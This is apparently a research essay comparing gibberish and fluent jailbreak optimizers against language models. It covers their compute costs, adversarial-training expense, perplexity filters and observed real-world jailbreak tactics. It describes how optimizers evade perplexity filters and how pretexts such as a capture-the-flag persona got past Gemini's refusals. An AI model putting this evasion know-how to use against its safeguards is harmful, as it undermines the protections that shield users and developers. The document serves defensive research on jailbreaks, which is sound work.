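The first term is GCG's usual loss, the second penalizes unlikely text, and α sets the balance between them. On 100 AdvBench requests, the success rate fell quickly as α rose, and soon dropped below the rate for the same requests with no suffix. At α = 0.1, the largest weight at which the attack still had any effect, 10-token suffixes succeeded on 52% of requests on average, compared with 32% for 20-token suffixes and 34% for 5-token ones. The middle length may have done best because a long suffix has more tokens that must all fit together, while a very short one gives the attack few tokens to adjust.

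The result is due more to GCG than to fluency. Paulus and colleagues timed GCG against Zhu's AutoDAN, which builds a readable suffix from left to right. Averaged over six target models, GCG took 20.6 minutes to optimize a suffix for one request and AutoDAN took 22.9 minutes, or 11% longer. On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN's suffixes had an average perplexity of 83, compared with 92,471 for GCG's. AutoDAN succeeded less often. On Vicuna-13B its success rate was 80.3%, compared with 95.4% for GCG, so each successful suffix took about a third longer to find. The fluency constraint that nearly disabled GCG therefore added a modest amount of time to a search designed for it.

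### Queries and model evaluations

Attacker models that revise their prompts need far fewer attempts than GCG. Mehrotra and colleagues report that TAP jailbroke GPT-4 on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries per request, while PAIR managed 60% with 37.7. Dividing queries by success rate gives 32 queries per success for TAP and 63 for PAIR. On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94% of requests, compared with 78% for PAIR, and used 60% fewer queries. Newer models have since superseded both GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

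In Chao and colleagues' setup, GCG makes 256,000 forward passes per request, almost 9,000 times TAP's number of queries. A rough calculation in tokens makes the two counts more comparable. Suppose each TAP query involves 5,000 tokens across all three models, including the prompts that the evaluator discards, and each GCG pass reads 60 tokens. TAP then processes 144,000 tokens per request and GCG about 15.4 million, roughly a hundred times as many. If TAP's models had ten times as many parameters as the model GCG was attacking, GCG would still use about ten times as much compute.

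The two methods also attacked different models. GCG needs gradients, so nobody outside OpenAI could have run it directly on GPT-4. But the comparison still shows that readable prompts don't have to cost more to find, since TAP's prompts are ordinary prose.

### Paying once for an attacker model

AdvPrompter does most of its computation during training. In their April 2024 preprint, Paulus and colleagues report that training the attacker on two A100 GPUs took an average of 16 hours and 12 minutes against 7-billion-parameter targets, and 20 hours and 4 minutes against 13-billion-parameter ones. The trained attacker then generated a suffix in one to two seconds. *ProAdvPrompter* (Di, He and colleagues, 2025) used AdvPrompter as a baseline and reported similar times, with 14.05 hours of training against Llama-3-8B and 1.7 seconds per suffix against Llama 2.

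Suppose a developer wants 2,000 adversarial prompts, each with its own suffix. At 20.6 minutes each, GCG needs about 687 hours. AdvPrompter needs 16.2 hours of training and, at 1.5 seconds per prompt, another 50 minutes of writing, or about 17 hours in total. The number of prompts at which the two methods take equally long is the training time divided by the time saved on each prompt. In minutes,

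$$n^{*}=\frac{972}{20.6-0.025}\approx 47$$

For a few dozen prompts, GCG is faster. Beyond about 47, the trained attacker is faster, and its lead grows with every prompt.

This calculation uses wall-clock time. AdvPrompter was trained on two GPUs, while HarmBench's figure of 20 minutes for a GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model was for one. If the 20.6 minutes also refer to one GPU, the break-even point in GPU-hours is about 94 prompts. AdvPrompter may also need retraining, because its prompts can stop working as the target model learns to refuse them. Each full retraining adds another 47 prompts to the wall-clock break-even point, so five rounds of training would break even after about 236 prompts. GCG's suffixes can become outdated in the same way, and replacing them requires a new search.

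In their 2024 preprint, Paulus and colleagues claimed that AdvPrompter generates prompts about 800 times faster than earlier optimizers. That is roughly the ratio of 20 minutes to 1.5 seconds, and it leaves out the time spent training the attacker. With training included, AdvPrompter is about 40 times faster for 2,000 prompts. In the abstract of the 2025 ICML version, they kept the statement that it writes prompts "in seconds" but dropped the 800-fold figure.

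One way to make a large set of gibberish prompts faster is to reuse a universal suffix, one string for many requests. Paulus and colleagues timed GCG's search for such a suffix at 5.6 hours, compared with 6.0 hours for AutoDAN. A developer could append it to all 2,000 requests and finish in a third of the 17 hours AdvPrompter takes to write 2,000 suffixes, but every prompt would have the same suffix. GCG could find only three universal suffixes in those 17 hours.

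### Gibberish from a trained generator

Training a generator also speeds up gibberish. In 2024, Liao and Sun introduced AmpleGCG, a language model that they fine-tuned on suffixes found by GCG so that it would write similar ones. Di and colleagues list it among the methods that generate a prompt in one or two seconds, alongside AdvPrompter. Whether to train a generator and whether to make the text readable are therefore separate choices:

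| | Search anew for each prompt | Train a generator first |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | GCG, 20.6 minutes | AmpleGCG, 1 to 2 seconds after training |
| Fluent | AutoDAN (Zhu's), 22.9 minutes | AdvPrompter, 1 to 2 seconds after training |

The time per prompt is several hundred times shorter in the right column than in the left, but it differs by about a tenth at most between rows.

The generators take different amounts of time to prepare. Di and colleagues write that AmpleGCG needs about 60,000 successful suffixes as training data, and that GCG takes about 20 minutes for each harmful request. Collecting the suffixes would take 20,000 hours if each required a separate run, but one GCG run tests many strings and can produce more than one that works. A single run for each of AdvBench's 520 requests would take 173 hours, so the true figure is probably between these two. Even at 173 hours, AmpleGCG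 would have to write about 520 prompts before it saved any time over GCG, compared with 47 for AdvPrompter.

AmpleGCG takes more compute to set up than AdvPrompter because it learns to imitate the output of a compute-intensive search, whereas AdvPrompter's search starts from tokens to which a language model already assigns high probability. A developer could presumably train a gibberish generator another way.

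### Cost per successful attack

A prompt that the target model already refuses adds little to its training, because the refusal is already probable and the loss is already low. The more useful figure is therefore the cost of each prompt that works. If training the attacker costs F, writing and checking one prompt costs c, and a share α of the prompts succeed, then each of n successful prompts costs

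$$\frac{F}{n}+\frac{c}{\alpha}$$

A larger dataset shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second, which grows as the target model becomes better defended. The table gives the results Paulus and colleagues report for AdvPrompter on AdvBench requests not used to train it. The last two columns divide 1.5 seconds and 20.6 minutes by each method's success rate in one attempt. They exclude the time needed to train the attacker and check the answers.

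| Target model | Success in one attempt | Success within ten attempts | Perplexity of suffixes | AdvPrompter, time per success | GCG, time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 80.3% | 100% | 7 | 1.9 seconds | 20.6 minutes |
| Falcon-7B | 78.8% | 98.1% | 10 | 1.9 seconds | 20.6 minutes |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% | 96.1% | 42 | 2.8 seconds | 20.6 minutes |
| Vicuna-7B | 33.4% | 87.5% | 12 | 4.5 seconds | 20.8 minutes |
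| Vicuna-13B | 19.5% | 67.5% | 16 | 7.7 seconds | 21.6 minutes |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 1.0% | 7.7% | 87 | 150 seconds | 87 minutes |

AdvPrompter had its lowest success rate and its highest perplexity against the well-defended Llama 2. Success and perplexity were only loosely related, though, since Mistral was easier to attack than Vicuna but the suffixes generated for it had more than twice the perplexity.

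GCG also had a low success rate on Llama 2, at 23.7% of requests, so AdvPrompter was still faster. To collect 2,000 successful prompts, a developer would need to generate about 200,000 with AdvPrompter, which would take roughly 100 hours including training. GCG would take about 2,900 hours. Running the target model on all 200,000 AdvPrompter prompts and judging the answers would add 278 hours at five seconds each, making this checking the largest part of AdvPrompter's total time.

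More sampling might not fill the gaps in coverage. On the requests used to train the attacker, AdvPrompter succeeded against Llama 2 in 8.0% of single attempts. If every request had been equally easy, ten attempts would have succeeded on 57% of them. They succeeded on only 17.6%, so the successes were concentrated on a small group of requests. A dataset of 2,000 successful prompts could consist mostly of variations on those requests.

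The success rates are also somewhat too high because they come from the keyword check that counted the harmless answer about cyberbullying as a success. When Paulus and colleagues switched to a GPT-4 judge that reads the answer, the rates fell by 10 to 15% for all methods, but the ranking stayed the same.

Later attackers needed less time per success on Llama 2. Paulus and colleagues gave their attacker a warm start by fine-tuning it on suffixes found against Vicuna-13B before training it against Llama 2. Success in one attempt rose from 1.0% to 12.5%, which cut the writing time per success from 150 seconds to 12. Average perplexity also rose, from 87 to 159.

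ProAdvPrompter, by Di and colleagues, places each request in a fixed template that spells out the desired answer, which makes it harder for the suffix to change the subject. It also replaces most of AdvPrompter's token-by-token search with a loop that takes less compute. In each round, the attacker writes several suffixes per request, the target model answers, and the attacker trains on the suffixes that worked, leaving out requests for which it already has plenty. Each round needs only about 100 examples. On the training requests, one round raised the rate of success within ten attempts against Llama 2 from 53% to 83%, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard 2.

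The finished attacker succeeded against Llama 2 in 81.7% of single attempts on new requests, as measured by the keyword check. Training against Llama-3-8B took 11.5 hours, about a fifth less than AdvPrompter's 14.05. Writing a suffix took 2.4 seconds because the template is about 300 tokens long, so each success against Llama 2 took about 3 seconds of writing on average. AdvPrompter's low success on a well-defended model was therefore partly due to its training method, and a better method removed most of the extra time within a year.

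The prompts have two drawbacks as training data. The suffixes had an average perplexity of 164 against Llama 2, and some are English words that do not form proper sentences. Every prompt also contains the same long template, so a model trained on them might learn to recognize the template. The template alone succeeded on 99 to 100% of requests against Vicuna and Mistral, so attacking these weakly defended models required no search, only writing the template once. Against Llama 2 and Llama 3, the template alone succeeded on about 1% of requests.

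### The price of a whole training run

In 2023, Jain and colleagues considered it computationally infeasible to train a model on prompts made by an optimizer, and used prompts written by human red-teamers instead. The following year, R2D2 trained a model on suffixes made by the GCG optimizer. Dékány and colleagues later estimated the cost of R2D2 and several other kinds of adversarial training on the same 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr. The others included PAP-AT, which trains on persuasive paraphrases, and MixAT, which adds continuous attacks to those paraphrases.

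| Training method | Attacks in the training data | Hardware and time | Training steps | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | GCG suffixes | 8 A100s, 16 hours | 2,000 | $192 |
| PAP-AT | Paraphrases | 2 A100s, 2 hours 50 minutes | 300 | $8.90 |
| MixAT | Paraphrases and continuous attacks | 1 H200, 2 hours 5 minutes | 300 | $10.60 |
| MixAT + GCG | As MixAT, with 10% GCG samples | 1 H200, 16 hours | 300 | $80.20 |

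The R2D2 estimate uses the running time that Mazeika and colleagues reported, while Dékány and colleagues trained the other three models themselves. The MixAT run cost $11.20 on two A100s. These prices cover the whole run, including the updates to the model. The paraphrases came from a commercial model and cost less than $1 per run.

R2D2 cost more than 20 times as much as PAP-AT, but it also ran for nearly seven times as many steps, so it cost about three times as much per step. Comparing MixAT with and without GCG is fairer, because the chip, the target model and the number of steps are the same. Replacing a tenth of the samples with GCG suffixes raised the cost from $10.60 to $80.20, so that tenth accounted for 87% of the total. Dékány and colleagues had already reduced the cost by running GCG for 100 steps instead of the 500 they used when testing the finished models.

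Adding GCG samples raised the cost by a similar factor for other models, about eightfold for both Llama-3-8B (from $8.30 to $64.20) and Qwen2.5-14B (from $30.20 to $242.70). Without GCG, costs grew roughly in line with model size.

These sums are small for a company that trains its own models, and a developer might reasonably pay them for better protection. On Zephyr, the extra $70 lowered the at-least-one ASR from 15% to 7.5%, a difference of three requests out of 40. Dékány and colleagues judged the extra computation too large in practice and left GCG out of their standard method. They had originally chosen paraphrases because these were strong, varied and cheap to generate.

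## Which attacks does a perplexity filter catch?

A developer who leaves gibberish out of the training data still needs some protection against it, and a perplexity filter can provide that with little compute. The system can block flagged prompts or send them for further checks. These filters catch almost every suffix that the original GCG produces, but few fluent attacks. Researchers have also adapted GCG and similar optimizers to evade them.

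### Whole-prompt and windowed filters

The simplest filter computes one perplexity for the whole prompt. Because perplexity depends on an average over all tokens, ordinary text can hide a gibberish suffix. Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens, each with a negative log-probability of 3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a 20-token suffix at 11 nats per token. The average and the perplexity are

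$$\frac{80\times 3+20\times 11}{100}=4.6,\qquad e^{4.6}\approx 100$$

A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would let this prompt through, although the suffix alone has a perplexity of e¹¹, or about 60,000. At these values, 21 ordinary tokens are enough to bring the whole prompt below 1,000. Most AdvBench requests are single short sentences, so tests on it probably make whole-prompt filters look more effective than they would be against an attacker who writes longer requests.

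A windowed filter computes the perplexity of each short stretch of the prompt and uses the highest value:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{W}(x)=\max_{j}\,\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=j}^{j+W-1}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here W is the number of tokens in a window. With W = 10, at least one window lies entirely inside the 20-token suffix and has a perplexity of about 60,000, however much ordinary text surrounds the suffix. A five-token suffix would fill only half a window. If the other half were ordinary text, the average would be 7 nats and the perplexity about 1,100, barely over the threshold. A shorter window would catch this suffix more easily, but a single rare word would also raise its perplexity more. Jain and colleagues tried windows of 2 to 20 tokens and found that 10 worked best on average. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*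 proposes labeling individual tokens as adversarial or ordinary.

Researchers set the threshold in different ways. Jain and colleagues used the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so the filter flags none of those requests. Zhu and colleagues chose 884, the value that flagged 10% of more than 20,000 prompts people had sent to ChatGPT. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a set of ready-made filters, gives a threshold of 1,845.65, the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG attack prompts. These thresholds need testing before use in another filter, because each depends on the model that does the scoring and on which part of the prompt it scores.

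### GCG suffixes and false alarms

In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on GCG prompts aimed at five open models with about 7 billion parameters, using each model to score the prompts aimed at it. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the prompts for one model and none for the other four, and the windowed filter let through none. Without a filter, the attacks had success rates of up to 96%.

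Jain and colleagues added the perplexity term to GCG's loss. At the largest weight where the attack still had any effect, nearly all prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The 10-token suffixes had the highest success rate, 52%, and also passed the windowed filter most often, in 32% of cases. If passing the filter and succeeding were unrelated, about one in six attempts with these suffixes would do both.

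The filters were much less accurate on ordinary prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The rates varied widely with the scoring model. The whole-prompt rate was 2.7% with Falcon and 11.1% with Vicuna, and the windowed rate ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco.

These rates matter because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic. If π is the share of prompts that are attacks, r the share of attacks the filter catches, and f the share of ordinary prompts it flags, then the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks is

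$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

If 1 prompt in 10,000 is a GCG attack, a million prompts contain 100 attacks. The whole-prompt filter would catch all 100 but also flag about 62,900 ordinary prompts, so only 1 in 630 flagged prompts would be an attack. The windowed filter would wrongly flag about 88,700. Jain and colleagues judged that losing so many ordinary queries would be untenable.

A perplexity filter can flag a harmless sentence because of a single typo. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, and the sentence has only a few, so one surprising token has a large effect.

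Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used prompt length to reduce a perplexity filter's false alarms. They ran GCG for 50 hours to make 1,407 prompts, scored them with GPT-2, and compared them with about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially single words and short phrases that contained code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. But a GCG prompt is rarely that short, because it consists of a complete request and a long suffix. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier, built from many small decision trees, on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens.

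They measured performance with the F2 score, which combines precision P, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, with recall R, the share of attacks that the classifier flags:

$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

The score gives recall more weight than precision, on the view that missing an attack is worse than flagging an ordinary prompt. A perplexity threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2% on the test set, and the classifier scored 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 working GCG prompts but missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks. When Alon and Kamfonas left out the handwritten prompts, its score rose to 99.1%. Because it still missed four GCG prompts, it could score that high only if it flagged almost none of the roughly 26,000 ordinary test prompts.

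That result probably overstates how well the classifier would work in practice. Most of the ordinary prompts came from question-answering and instruction datasets, and only about 7,000 of the 175,000 came from people's conversations with GPT-4. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that data from real use would be better. An attacker could also shorten the suffix, as Jain and colleagues did.

One of NVIDIA's checks uses length more simply, by skipping any prompt of 20 words or fewer. This excludes most of the short prompts that Alon and Kamfonas found troublesome. For longer prompts, it computes separate perplexities for the beginning and the end. NVIDIA reports that the check caught 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks and flagged 0.04% of harmless prompts. The 49 catches follow from the threshold, which NVIDIA set at the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG prompts. The false-alarm rate is more informative,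 and it is more than 150 times lower than the average for Jain and colleagues' whole-prompt filter, though on different data.

### Fluent attacks

A perplexity filter is unlikely to catch text that is more predictable than ordinary prompts. The suffixes from Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN have a perplexity of 12, while the median for user prompts is 126. The filter in their experiment scored only the suffix, which made detection easier than in real use, where the start of the suffix is unknown. It reduced GCG's success rate from 96% to zero but left AutoDAN's at 88%. To bring AutoDAN's rate below 60%, the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts.

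Later tests also found that perplexity filters catch gibberish attacks far more often than fluent ones. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) pooled 1,040 prompts each from GCG and three fluent methods, then removed the 20% with the highest perplexity. This removed 827 GCG prompts and only 5 of the 3,120 fluent ones. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested attacks that hide instructions in an email the model will read. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an optimizer that produced unreadable text, but poorly against readable attacks.

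*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested filters against 100 jailbreak prompts collected from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, Discord and GitHub. The prompts used role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings. The study ran each prompt on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and scored it at five thresholds, which produced 3,000 records, 346 of them successful jailbreaks. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records.

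The 3,000 records contain only 100 distinct prompts, each appearing 30 times, and a prompt that doesn't trigger the strictest threshold can't trigger the looser ones. The result is therefore closer to zero detections in 100 trials than in 3,000, which is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. The prompts also included no gibberish, so the experiment didn't confirm that this detector would flag a GCG suffix. The result is still consistent with 2023 work in which Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed 23 handwritten jailbreaks.

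Windowed filters can catch some attacks that look fluent overall. In *LatentBreak* (2025), a filter with ten-token windows left both AutoDAN and GCG with almost no successes, but prompts that reworded the request while keeping its meaning still often worked. AutoDAN may have done so much worse here than against whole-prompt filters because its prompts are long. A 500-token prompt has 491 overlapping ten-token windows, and a single high-perplexity window is enough to flag it. Long ordinary prompts can be flagged the same way, so a developer who wants few false alarms has to raise the threshold.

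NVIDIA also offers a check for long, predictable prompts. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is high. GCG suffixes score low because their perplexity is so large, but a long handwritten role-play scores high. At its default threshold, the check caught 31% of a mixed set of jailbreaks and flagged 7.4% of harmless prompts. Length and low perplexity alone don't separate attacks from harmless requests, because long, well-written prompts are common in ordinary use.

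Filters that assess what a prompt means do better against fluent attacks. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) reports that a perplexity filter left PAIR's success rate unchanged at 57%, while the safety classifier Llama Guard reduced it to 32% by checking prompts and to 24% by checking answers. According to *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), less than 5% of jailbreaks got through in most cases when both prompts and answers were checked, though attacks that disguised their meaning were harder to stop. NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, a classifier trained on examples of jailbreaks, missed 4.35% of the jailbreaks in a public collection and flagged 0.42% of the harmless prompts.

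### Optimizers adapted to the filter

These comparisons mostly test GCG as published against a filter it was never designed to pass. A fairer comparison would hold every attack to the same filter and count how much computation each one uses. Boreiko and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, set up such a comparison. They didn't want to score prompts with a large language model, because the scores would depend on the choice of model and nobody could easily explain them. They used an N-gram model instead, which estimates the probability of each token from how often it follows the previous few tokens in a collection of text. Theirs is a bigram model, so it looks only at the one token before:

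$$p(w_i\mid w_{i-1})\approx\frac{\text{number of times } w_{i-1}w_i \text{ occurs}}{\text{number of times } w_{i-1} \text{ occurs}}$$

The token-pair counts come from 1 trillion tokens of text. A person can look up any flagged pair and see how rare it is, and the score is the same whichever model is under attack.

The filter computes bigram perplexity in windows of eight tokens and flags a prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of natural text would pass. It is much higher than the thresholds for GPT-2 or Vicuna because a bigram model predicts each token from only the previous one, which makes all text harder to predict. They measured the attacker's effort in FLOPs, which put short model evaluations and long generated answers on the same scale.

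Boreiko and colleagues then adapted existing attacks so that their prompts would pass the filter. Success rates against recent safety-trained models were lower than earlier papers had reported, but the adapted optimizers still clearly outperformed attacks written by language models. The successful optimizers relied on rare token pairs, including some that never occurred in the trillion tokens and others typical of code or Reddit posts. When Boreiko and colleagues replaced the bigram score with the target model's own perplexity, the attacks needed more computation but succeeded just as often, so the result doesn't depend only on the bigram model's simplicity.

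PRS, one of the strong optimizers, makes random changes to a suffix and keeps those that help. It starts from a human-written prompt template, and the FLOP comparison doesn't count the effort of writing it. As with ProAdvPrompter's template, some of the attack's success may come from the human-written text.

A prompt can pass this filter without being fluent. The threshold of 38,276 corresponds to an average of 10.55 nats per token. A window with four token pairs at 16 nats and four at 5 nats averages 10.5 and passes. Each of the four rarer tokens would have a probability of about one in nine million given the token before it, and a person would probably see the result as gibberish. An optimizer can therefore pass the filter by placing its most useful rare pairs among common ones. A stricter threshold would allow fewer rare pairs but would flag more ordinary text.

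### Can developers leave gibberish to the filter?

Filters catch GCG suffixes so reliably that a developer might leave gibberish out of the training data. This could save a lot, since even a small share of GCG suffixes accounted for most of the cost of a MixAT run. The case for leaving it out depends on four assumptions: the filter is always present, optimizers cannot produce prompts that pass it, its false alarms are tolerable, and a model learns nothing else from gibberish.

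Whether the filter is present depends on who runs the model. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can check every prompt, and Google's Gemini report suggests that the check may add no computation, because the model already computes token probabilities. Other deployments often have no filter. NVIDIA's perplexity checks run only if the person setting up the system adds them to the configuration, according to its *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*. Pratap and colleagues note that models running on a user's own computer lack the moderation that comes with commercial services.

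Refusal training, by contrast, is part of every copy of the model. But Jain and colleagues point out that anyone who has the parameters can fine-tune the refusals away without needing an adversarial prompt. Training on gibberish helps most when a business builds a product on an open model without adding a filter, because the product's users can send it any prompt but can't change its parameters.

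Optimizers can find suffixes that pass a perplexity filter. In mid-2023 it was plausible that they could not, because Jain and colleagues had found that a perplexity term ruined GCG. But in results from the same year, Zhu and colleagues' version of GCG with a perplexity penalty still succeeded after filtering on 21% of requests against Vicuna-7B and 70% against Guanaco-7B, compared with 4% and 28% without a suffix. AutoDAN did better still, and Boreiko and colleagues later adapted optimizers to a filter that was the same for every attack. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports suffixes that took little computation to find and had a median perplexity of 23, well within the range of ordinary instructions.

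This assumption fails, but that alone doesn't justify training on ordinary GCG suffixes, which the filter would still catch. The filter misses optimized prompts that are fluent or just common enough to stay under its threshold. A developer with a filter could run the optimizer against the model and the filter together and train only on the prompts that get past both.

False alarms can be tolerable or make a filter impractical, depending on the filter's design. The table applies each filter's reported rates to a million prompts that include 100 attacks of the kind used to test that filter.

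| Filter | Attacks in the test | Attacks caught | False alarms per million prompts | Share of flagged prompts that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, whole prompt | GCG | Nearly all | 62,900 | 1 in 630 |
| Jain and colleagues, windowed | GCG | All | 88,700 | 1 in 890 |
| NVIDIA, perplexity of beginning and end | GCG | 98% | 400 | 1 in 5 |
| NVIDIA, length divided by perplexity | Mixed jailbreaks | 31% | 74,400 | 1 in 2,400 |
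| NVIDIA, trained classifier | Public jailbreaks | 96% | 4,200 | 1 in 45 |

The rates come from different sets of harmless prompts, so small differences mean little, but the range from 400 to 88,700 per million is large enough to matter. Llama 2 wrongly refuses about 500 per million everyday requests. A GCG filter that skips short prompts could therefore cause about as many wrongful refusals as Llama 2's safety training did, while Jain and colleagues' filters would cause more than a hundred times as many.

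The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens to the flagged prompt. Jain and colleagues suggest passing it to another defence instead of rejecting it. For example, a language model can paraphrase the prompt, which usually breaks a gibberish suffix but preserves an ordinary question. A false alarm then adds some computation and may make the answer slightly worse. This would still happen more often to people who write code, make spelling mistakes or use languages the scoring model handles poorly, because their prompts would trigger the filter more often.

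The filter experiments can't show whether training on gibberish teaches a model anything beyond refusing gibberish, because they measure only what a filter flags and don't involve training a model. If learning to refuse gibberish also helped a model refuse other attacks, the suffixes could be worth generating even if a filter caught all of them.

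## Which kind resembles the attacks seen in deployment?

Most adversarial prompts collected from real users are readable and handwritten, and they usually rely on role-play or a pretext. Optimized suffixes rarely appear in these collections. Fluent attacks are therefore the closer match to attacks seen in deployment. However, experienced attackers often send encoded text, which is neither fluent nor produced by an optimizer, and the fluent prompts that attacker models write may not resemble anything a user would send.

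### Jailbreaks in chat logs and on forums

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a study from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, catalogues the tactics of ordinary chatbot users. The researchers took the single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged in two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose users had not been asked to attack the model. To remove undisguised harmful requests, they sent the prompts to a lightly safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful answer, as judged by Llama Guard. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics by hand. They then used GPT-4 to extract the plain request from each prompt in the full set and name every tactic it found, including new ones.

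This produced 105,438 tactics, or 6.3 per prompt on average. After the researchers merged tactics with similar definitions, 5,688 remained. Users put content warnings before harmful text, threatened the model with blame if it didn't comply, or presented the harm as a joke. The researchers describe the common tactics as tricks of style, syntax, formatting, genre and context, all of which a person can use without an optimizer.

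By the same count, prompts from the attacker models PAIR and TAP contained about 4.7 tactics each, and three existing safety training sets contained about 2. Users therefore seem to combine more tactics in one prompt than these attacker models do. The numbers of distinct tactics are harder to compare, because the researchers found PAIR's 162 in only 400 prompts but examined 16,850 prompts from users. The list of 5,688 user tactics is also probably incomplete. LMSYS-Chat-1M yielded 2,526 distinct tactics and WildChat 3,903, so only about 740 appeared in both, assuming the merging worked the same way each time. A third log would probably have added many more.

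Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites or included in open datasets. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, about 1.5 times the length of an ordinary shared prompt. They grouped prompts with similar wording and examined the 11 largest groups. The earliest consists of variations on "Do Anything Now". Prompts in other groups tell the model that it is in a developer mode, have it play two characters who give opposite answers, or set the request in a fictional world. None of the 11 groups is built around an optimized suffix.

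This absence is weaker evidence than it seems. Zou and colleagues published GCG in July 2023, more than halfway through the period. Grouping by wording would also tend to separate prompts with different suffixes, so they would probably fall into the small groups, which made up about nine-tenths of the total.

A third study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), compared users' messages in jailbreak attempts and normal chat, using a sample of about 104,000 conversations from a set of 2.2 million. On a scale from −1 to 1, the differences in predictability, vocabulary and other features averaged 0.016, and the researchers treat anything under 0.15 as negligible. If gibberish were common in jailbreak attempts, they should have been less predictable than normal chat. But the researchers counted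 a conversation as a jailbreak attempt whenever a classifier rated the user's side as toxic. That includes plain insults and leaves out politely worded pretexts, so the result is only loose evidence about adversarial prompts.

### What companies and professional attackers report

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, draw on more than 80 red-teaming operations at Microsoft. They found that simple techniques often worked as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. For example, one model usually refused typed illegal requests but often complied when the team wrote the instructions on an image. They mention suffixes only to note that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on forums. They give no counts for this, and their operations simulate attacks rather than record real ones.

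Google has more direct evidence, because it can examine what attackers send to its model Gemini. In its January 2025 threat report, Google described only a handful of low-effort jailbreak attempts, according to Computer Weekly. One government-backed group pasted in publicly available jailbreak prompts and added basic coding instructions. Fortune (2025) also describes a group trying several public prompts in turn.

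Later attackers wrote their own pretexts, and none of the following accounts involves an optimized suffix. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an actor linked to China who asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a compromised system. After Gemini refused, the actor posed as a contestant in a capture-the-flag exercise, a kind of hacking competition, and received useful information. The actor then used the same story in prompts about phishing and exploiting software. An Iranian group posed as a student finishing a university project. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes attackers who told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor. Google had reported similar expert personas in February, along with a growing underground trade in jailbreak services.

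OpenAI's threat reports are less helpful on this question. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, but that count can't be used to estimate how often any kind of adversarial prompt occurs. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes actors who use several models together with websites and social media accounts.

Skilled attackers use different methods. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examines 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Some had submitted their jailbreaks to Anthropic's bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, and others had worked with the British and American government AI safety institutes. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks use ciphers to disguise both the request and the answer. The other nine use techniques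 such as role-play, prompt injection and adversarial suffixes, so optimized suffixes are a small minority. They may have come from the academic papers that supplied part of the collection.

A ciphered request is as unreadable as a gibberish suffix, but it takes no search to produce. The attacker fills in a template and applies an encoding rule, and can do this for any request. Training data made up only of GCG suffixes and fluent prompts would contain no prompts of this kind.

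### How the records are skewed

Every collection of real attacks omits the ones that nobody noticed or saved, so it can understate or overstate the share that is gibberish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 200 gibberish attacks and 800 fluent ones, so 20% are gibberish. If a filter blocks 95% of the gibberish without recording it, and reviewers notice half of the fluent attacks, the log will contain 10 gibberish attacks and 400 fluent ones, or about 2% gibberish. If the filter does record what it blocks, and reviewers notice only a tenth of the fluent attacks, the log will contain 190 gibberish attacks and 80 fluent ones, or about 70% gibberish.

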